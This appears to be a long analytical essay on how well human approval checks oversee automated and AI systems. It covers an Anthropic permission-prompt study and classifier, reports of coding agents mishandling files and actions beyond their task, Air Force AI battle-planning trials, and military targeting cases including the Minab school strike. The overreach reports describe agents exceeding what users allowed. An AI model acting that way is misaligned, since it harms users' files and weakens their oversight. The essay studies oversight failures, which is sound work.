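Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command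 that could delete their own files.

An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six of those it let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This suggests that people mostly caught commands that were also easy for the classifier to catch. Anthropic, which has an interest in agents that run without interruption, made the classifier the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

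The same pattern appears in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves a command that runs a script also approves whatever the script contains.

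Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote their own standing rules about what an agent could do, and saw a prompt only when their rule was to ask. On average, they saw prompts for 5.7 of seven actions that went beyond the agent's task and approved 3.8 of them. A comparison group saw prompts for all seven and approved an average of 3.2. The rules may have already blocked the actions that people most objected to, which could explain part of the higher approval rate but not the higher total number of approvals.

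Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Users may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of vigilance. But a plan also gives the user a single decision they can understand, at a point when changing the plan takes little effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they watched an agent depended on the perceived risk of the task, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue.

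These results are a problem for designs that rely on a person's judgement. If someone detects 5% of errors, a checkpoint placed with Zhou and colleagues' formula mostly adds delay, and the accuracy curve in Kaza and colleagues' rule leaves out the number of cases a person has already approved. If one prompt in a thousand concerns a dangerous command and each prompt takes five seconds to read, people who detect 17% of dangerous commands spend about eight hours reading prompts for each one they stop, and people who detect 5% spend about 28 hours. If a filter passed on only the doubtful commands, so that one prompt in 20 was dangerous, people who detect 17% would spend about ten minutes. It is unknown whether people would still detect 17% with such a filter, though they should have more reason to read prompts that are often justified.

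An organisation can test whether its approvals still work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than it is configured to be. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal, which the system blocks before it takes effect, to see whether reviewers notice. Such tests need many planted errors. With 20 of them, a reviewer who detects 17% would find about three and one who detects 5% would find one. That difference could easily be chance, so the organisation would have to pool results from many reviewers.

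## Evidence from military operations and exercises

Armed forces have supervised automated systems under time pressure for decades, and they investigate in detail when a decision kills the wrong people. These investigations show people waiting and checking in real danger, but each covers a single case, and the investigators already knew the outcome.

### A captain who waited

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. The airliner headed towards the ship on its normal route to Dubai. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from tapes recorded by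 Aegis, the ship's system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles.

The ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, crew members reported it as an F-14 fighter. They relied on a single reply to an identification signal, in a code that Iranian F-14s used. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed the signal at the airport and its range setting did not follow the airliner. Aegis's main radar system held only the code that the control tower had given Flight 655.

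Captain Rogers, the commander, said he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions to support the report of a fighter. He waited about two more minutes while the crew sent more radio warnings, which nobody answered. Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it had been climbing since take-off.

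The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this report on without looking at his console, which showed the altitude rising. He later told investigators that he had no reason to doubt the people reporting. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude.

The captain did wait, but the evidence that arrived while he waited was false, and nobody took the few seconds needed to check and correct it. A medical team suggested that the crew member who reported the descent was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. Three others on watch supported him, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached the conclusion independently. If they were repeating his report, their agreement added no evidence, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe.

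The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the check would have mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, checking the altitude had almost no value of information, since neither answer would have changed the decision.

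Crowe's view depends on how low the captain's action threshold already was. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck the frigate USS Stark, whose commander had judged the approaching aircraft harmless. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait until someone fired at them. After missing a threat, an organisation may reasonably decide that misses are worse than it had assumed, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

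### Patriot and Aegis

Fifteen years later, US Army crews made the opposite mistake with Patriot, a ground-based missile defence system that, like Aegis, tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it classified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two systems, which offer their operators much the same choices:

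| What the system does | Name in Aegis | Name in Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Shows tracks, and the operator identifies them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrines, which the crew can switch on separately | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats, and the operator decides whether to fire | Auto SM | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
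| Fires unless the operator stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

The Army and the Navy gave their operators different amounts of discretion within these modes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training emphasised routine drills over judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also taught crews that parts of the system might fail.

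The Army chose its default because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could make the defence too late. An aircraft usually allows more time, so the default designed for missiles removed checks that crews would have had time to make. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit its mission in Iraq.

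The default also affected crews who were not using it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in the semiautomatic mode, and an operator approved firing at a track that the system had misidentified. These operators had the authority to refuse, but their training and the system's earlier success had led them to trust it and engage early.

Both accidents were false alarms. The Patriot operators accepted the system's wrong classification, whereas the Vincennes crew believed one another over the system's accurate data. Neither crew checked the claim it acted on. Giving people more discretion can therefore replace a machine's errors with their own, unless they also have the time and the habit of checking.

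Some accounts make the Vincennes crew's error sound more like a rejected AI assessment than it was. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to Crowe, Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types, which was left to human judgement. Its data showed a climbing aircraft with a code that fitted an airliner, though Crowe noted that an attacker could have used such a code to disguise itself. The crew misread the evidence rather than overruling a machine that had reached the right conclusion.

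Two accidents also can't show which organisation's approach is safer. The services faced different threats, and military observers widely regard both systems' records as successful. To compare the approaches, one would need to know how often each led to correct and incorrect decisions to fire or hold fire.

An organisation's rule for what to do when time runs out may matter as much as the discretion it gives its staff. A 1991 Navy training manual, written three years after the Vincennes accident, told crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that gave no valid identification. If time was short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the contact was an enemy.

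### What the Navy built in response

The Stark and Vincennes cases led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes the decision aid that the programme developed for air defence. The paper argues that experienced officers rarely weigh options by calculation when time is short. Instead, they recognise the type of situation from past cases, or build a story that explains the evidence, and then know which response fits. The designers therefore arranged the information in the aid to match this way of thinking.

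The aid also showed how a contact's behaviour had changed over time. An officer with complete data would use about a dozen variables to judge an aircraft, and two or three of them alone are rarely decisive. For example, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but altitudes in between are hard to classify. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Its altitude at that moment was little help in judging it, but its steady climb was evidence against an attack.

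Hutchins and colleagues treat the idea that such displays reduce errors as a hypothesis to test in their experiments. One reason for doubt is that recognition contributed to the error on the Vincennes. The crew had warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend and knew that F-14s were flying from Bandar Abbas, so they quickly concluded that they were under attack when they were not. An aid that helps people recognise familiar patterns needs to make contrary evidence equally easy to see.

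### The Air Force's trials with AI tools

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software companies and a military programming team spent about two weeks in Las Vegas, working near serving officers to build AI tools for planning simulated battles. The published results come mostly from press releases and interviews.

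The first trial, in April 2025, paired US and Canadian air battle managers with five software teams. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the managers worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, their average decision time was about a seventh as long. Because the AI-aided scenario always came second, some of the gain may have come from practice, as in the 2023 ship experiment.

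The second trial, that summer, involved seven software teams. The task was to match weapons to targets. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without AI.

In September 2025, operators from the US, Canada and the UK took part in the third, which asked for complete plans of action. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool's plans were valid far more often than people's. The published figures for all three, and for a larger trial in May 2026 that combined their tasks, are:

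| Trial | Task | People without AI | With AI, or AI alone | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Time not given | About a seventh of the time | AI "on par" with people |
| Summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | AI "on par" with people |
| September 2025 | Produce complete plans of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, 48% of people's |
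| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | Not given |

In the second trial, 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, which is less favourable than "on par" suggests. Its developers could have raised this above 90% with a single adjustment. Major General Claude, who worked on the trials, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that not all of the AI's plans were viable and that the faults were subtle. In an example of his quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

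The published speeds leave out the time someone needs to find such faults. Suppose 70% of a tool's plans are valid and an officer takes a minute to check each one, accepting the first that passes. If the checks are perfect, this takes about 1.4 minutes on average. If the checks catch only half of the faulty plans, the officer finishes slightly sooner, but about 18% of the accepted plans are faulty. Even with checking, using the tool is much faster than writing a plan by hand, so a crew should usually have time to check more carefully.

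Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the 97% figure from the third trial belongs to a single tool, whose developers had reformatted all the data and written guidance in advance. The human competitors had the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, an hour to solve them and a lot of pressure. The humans also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The comparison therefore shows how well one carefully prepared tool did against people outside their usual work. Neither percentage measures the decisions of a person who has a tool.

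Colonel Ohlund, who directed the trials, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and in the May 2026 trial, developers connected tools for three of the steps. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time, so it matters where in the sequence a person checks the output.

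That trial included members of the Space Force as well as Air Force officers. The figure of five or six taskings comes from one officer, who was comparing his team's speed with its speed a week earlier (quoted in Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Both the tools and the officers' experience with them changed during that week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

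A later DASH trial in 2026 also had a crew from both services, led by a member of the Space Force. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured how operators worked with and without the tools, but gives no performance figures.

### What the Air Force has not published

The published accounts do not report how often operators waited for more evidence, how often they checked a recommendation before acting on it, or what happened when they did either. They also leave out how often operators accepted invalid plans and rejected valid ones. An officer could score well on speed and number of options by approving plans without reading them.

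The Air Force may well have some of this information. Researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second trial. The software in the later 2026 trial recorded how operators carried out each run. To study waiting, the researchers would need to know when each recommendation appeared, what the operator looked at next, when the operator decided, and whether the recommendation was valid.

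The second trial also started from targets that had already been identified, so it could not have reproduced the mistake on the Vincennes or the Patriot misclassifications. In the 2026 combined trial, according to Ohlund, the tools also identified and categorised contacts. An error at that stage would affect every later step, and a plan could assign a suitable weapon to a misidentified target.

Faster planning could still help commanders wait. Ohlund says the software explores many plans and commanders carry out only some of them, which keeps options open as the situation develops. If a plan is ready in one minute instead of 19, the commander can spend the other 18 gathering evidence and still act at the same time. The trials could have measured whether commanders would use the time this way or act 18 minutes sooner.

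### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience.

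For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shapes of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They answered first. In eight of the nine conditions, they then saw advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

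The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did. The paper's summary tables show that cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23%, while its main comparison gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, but the ratio is similar in both.

Participants were about as likely to change their answers after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. In the main comparison, the public changed 12.1% of answers after the AI's advice and 11.1% after the analyst's, while the cadets changed 6.5% after the AI's and 6.1% after the analyst's. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, but this description had little effect on the public. The cadets' greater reliance on the tested adviser was sensible given what they were told, but that adviser was no more accurate,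 because the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random.

On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, accuracy in practice, trust in AI and AI background. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. In earlier experiments, answering first often made people less likely to accept wrong advice, so these rates might be higher if the advice came first.

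The two groups seemed equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But this measure may be flawed. The design would give the public about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone whose first answer was right and who kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. As about half of the advice was correct, such cases could account for much of the 45%.

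Kahn and colleagues favour training as the explanation for why cadets followed wrong advice less often, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, worried more about its dangers and were less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. But neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice, and the groups differed in other ways that might explain the gap.

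The cadets were more skilled at the task, answering correctly 77% of the time in practice, while the public's 52% was barely better than guessing between two options. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so following the advice would not necessarily be a bias. But practice accuracy didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation. The cadets may also have tried harder, since they got a small amount of course credit for taking part. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people's experience of AI changed in between.

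The experiment measured whether people abandoned an answer but did not let them postpone one. On the harder aircraft, one of the three features was completely hidden, so even careful participants sometimes could not check the advice. Letting participants wait for the hidden feature to appear in the same task, at the risk of the aircraft getting closer, would also test whether military training makes people better at deciding when to wait.

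## Rules that settle in advance when to wait

An overseer with a minute to decide can hardly work out how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do. Someone else can do this beforehand and turn the result into a rule, as the US Navy did when it told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Such a rule can set what people must do when in doubt, who must confirm a decision, or what happens if nobody answers in time.

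Suppose a warship's system requests permission to fire and gets no answer within a minute. Its designers must choose whether it then fires or holds fire. With the losses used earlier (100 for a false alarm and 25 for a miss), firing by default is better only if more than 80% of the contacts in unanswered requests are hostile, which is the same as the action threshold. If 30% are hostile, the average loss is 70 for firing by default and 7.5 for holding fire.

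The right default depends on the share of real threats among unanswered requests, which may differ a lot from the share among all contacts. Overseers are most likely to miss a request when many arrive at once, and that may happen during a real attack. Designers who choose a default from records of quiet days could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Doubt and verification in the law of armed conflict

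For attacks on land, the law of armed conflict sets the opposite default to the Navy's. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school, home or place of worship is not in military use.

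The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Human Rights Watch points out that the duty to verify targets still binds them in their 2026 war because it is also part of customary law. The Pentagon long disputed the presumption of civilian status but added a version of it to its Law of War Manual in 2023.

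The treaty doesn't state how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, almost every attack would be unlawful, since no identification is certain. If only an even balance of evidence counted as doubt, an attacker could strike when 51% sure that the target was lawful. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single fixed level of certainty, which they say doesn't reflect how armed forces select targets. Their view is consistent with the calculation of the action threshold, which changes with the harm that each error would do.

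### How much delay "feasible" demands

The treaty does not say how many minutes an attacker must wait. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains what the treaty requires in practice. An attacker in doubt must get more information before attacking, and a bombing raid based on suspicion alone breaks the law. The attacker need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment but must use the best means reasonably available. If time has passed since the planning, the attacker must check that nothing has changed. When a target appears suddenly, a faster analysis is acceptable if it follows criteria set beforehand and still allows for precautions.

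Quéguiner gives an example of a feasible delay from the 1999 war over Kosovo. NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large convoys. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off the attack. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that NATO may still be liable, because the planners should have had these doubts before the first attack.

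He also writes that if an aircrew finds that its target displays a protective emblem such as a red cross, it must stop, report this and ask for confirmation. The attack stays suspended unless the crew receives confirmation that the target is military. Aircrews can sometimes call off an attack even after launching a weapon. In the same war, a pilot who noticed a church beside an enemy radar steered the weapon away to explode in the woods.

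How far military interests can limit the duty is disputed. When Britain signed the protocol, it interpreted "feasible" as whatever was practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of the operation. That reading would let a commander call any check infeasible if it slowed the attack. Britain added humanitarian considerations to its interpretation when it ratified the protocol.

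A commander who makes a mistake in good faith, after taking all feasible precautions, does not break the law. Lawyers who reviewed the 1999 bombing for the international tribunal on Yugoslavia advised against judging precautions by one incident if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases. But a force that identifies 99% of its targets correctly still hits ten wrong ones in 1,000 strikes.

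### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (last updated in 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive does include a default for engagements that go on too long. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

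Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they engage objects such as incoming missiles.

In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. He gave the example of a planned space-based interceptor that would have to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. A person who took a minute to approve the shot would use two-thirds of that time.

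Updating the directive might not affect target selection, where AI is already spreading fastest. The directive governs weapons, and software that proposes targets for people to approve is not a weapon. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person can satisfy the directive even if the person chose the wrong building.

### Two people before acting on a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

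Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, two reviewers together accept only 4% of wrong matches but reject 19% of correct ones. The rule thus reduces false alarms but increases misses, which makes sense if a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed identification. The gain is smaller if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If one wrong match in ten is a lookalike who would fool anyone, at least 10% of wrong matches will be accepted however many reviewers there are.

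The Act's preamble says that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. This log shows that two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they checked it.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to detention or deportation. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

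Under the Act, police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority to use live facial recognition in public places, but in an urgent case they can start first and request permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. This lets police act without delay while keeping the review. It works best for actions that people can undo, which is only partly true of an arrest made in the meantime.

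Article 14 was due to apply to these identification systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027, so the two-person check is not yet binding.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps commanders choose targets.

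The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Much of what is known about AI's part comes from officials who spoke anonymously about it:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring base | Commercial satellite images |
| US missiles hit the school | UN investigators and anonymous US officials; the US government has not accepted responsibility |
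| The US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility | Anonymous officials |
| Planners entered the site into Maven, and it emerged as a recommended first-day target | Anonymous officials |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information | Anonymous officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| An AI system decided on the attack by itself | No public evidence |

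Admiral Cooper, who heads Centcom, the US command responsible for the war, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). General Petraeus, who once headed Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Neither statement shows what that person looked at or for how long.

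The known error was years old and in a record kept by people. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. These reviews took place long before the war, which counts against blaming speed or AI alone.

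Speed may still have removed the last chance to find it. Officials told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming air assault shortened the time for finalising targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. If the planners compared Maven's recommendation only with the database behind it, the two would have agreed and the planners would have learned nothing new.

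The legal presumption about schools also gave no protection if nobody doubted what the site was, and someone reading the database would have seen a naval facility. But the duty to verify applies even when there is no doubt, and UN investigators concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. They found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding.

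Two checks that might have caught the error were optional. In US doctrine, vetting a target's intelligence is an "optional process", although a former senior official said that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war. Reviews by specialists in civilian harm were routine but not mandatory, and none of these specialists reviewed the school. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

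How much verification is feasible depends on staffing. If comparing a target with recent images takes ten minutes, ten people could check 1,000 targets in about 17 hours each, while one person would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the law judged feasibility only by the staff on duty, a government could weaken its duty to verify by cutting staff.

### The dispute over speed

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five people from human rights groups, research institutes and a university.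 None represented the Pentagon or a defence company, so the hearing was a poor test of the case for acting quickly. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with a similar concern, that their department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that although AI can shorten observation and analysis to almost nothing, the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent who doesn't accept this limit can act many times before the person has finished. The article limits this argument to certain kinds of decision and focuses mainly on cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it, which fell below a year around 2021, below a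 month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits hours for someone to approve a repair may be too late.

Delay can also lead to deaths. An air defence crew that waits for certainty may lose its ship. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical target, a commander responsible for scores of deaths who is about to leave a known location for an unknown one. Waiting may let him go on killing, but he is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks, which a strike would almost certainly end. The article accepts that targeting will become much faster, but argues that only a person can weigh these risks against each other.

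Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that people can approve an AI's false assessment within seconds, especially if they trust machines too much. Hehir also argues that the law falls behind as the number of strikes grows, because it weighs civilian harm strike by strike. The US and Israel said they had hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war. Hehir's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

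If approvers can't verify anything, their approval doesn't make the decision more accurate. It does give people someone to blame, and it may lead them to believe that a check has taken place. If they relax their own checks as a result, formal approval is worse than none.

The article in The Cipher Brief partly agrees, but it overstates the problem with human review. It argues that repeating the AI's work defeats much of the purpose of using AI, and that not repeating it defeats much of the purpose of having a reviewer. A reviewer can do something in between, such as spending two minutes on a recent satellite image to look at evidence that the database may lack, without repeating Maven's work.

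War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is the average time between strikes, and reviewers could have had longer for each target. Thirty teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes per target, and more if they had started before the war. More strikes therefore require more reviewers or an earlier start, but the figure doesn't show that review is impossible.

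Much of the dispute depends on who sets the deadline. When a missile is approaching, the opponent sets it. At Minab, the United States chose the day of the attack, and the school was a fixed target. Planners wanted to strike many targets at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but postponing one site out of more than 1,000 would probably have done little harm to that plan. The case for removing human review is strong for missile defence and weak for fixed targets in a planned attack, although the same army may want one procedure for both.

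Whether to wait also depends on whether the action can be reversed. A defender can install a software repair at once, much as European police can start an urgent search before getting permission, and reverse the repair if a later review finds a fault, but nobody can reverse a strike on a building.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a similar line by setting. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but wants people to decide in close combat on the ground. In 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and authorised his men to fire when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His case shows that a person's judgement can fail even when every source agrees, and he says an AI system that flagged contradictions might have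 helped.

Armed forces could also use AI to speed up checking. A War on the Rocks article proposes an AI system that challenges each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, which probably don't share the military database's errors.

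Planners still need a rule for what happens to a target after a warning. Suppose such a tool flags 50 of 1,000 targets and planners have time to review only 20 of them before the attack. If flagged targets stay on the list until someone removes them, the force strikes the 30 unreviewed targets. If flagged targets come off the list until someone clears them, the force holds off on striking those 30.
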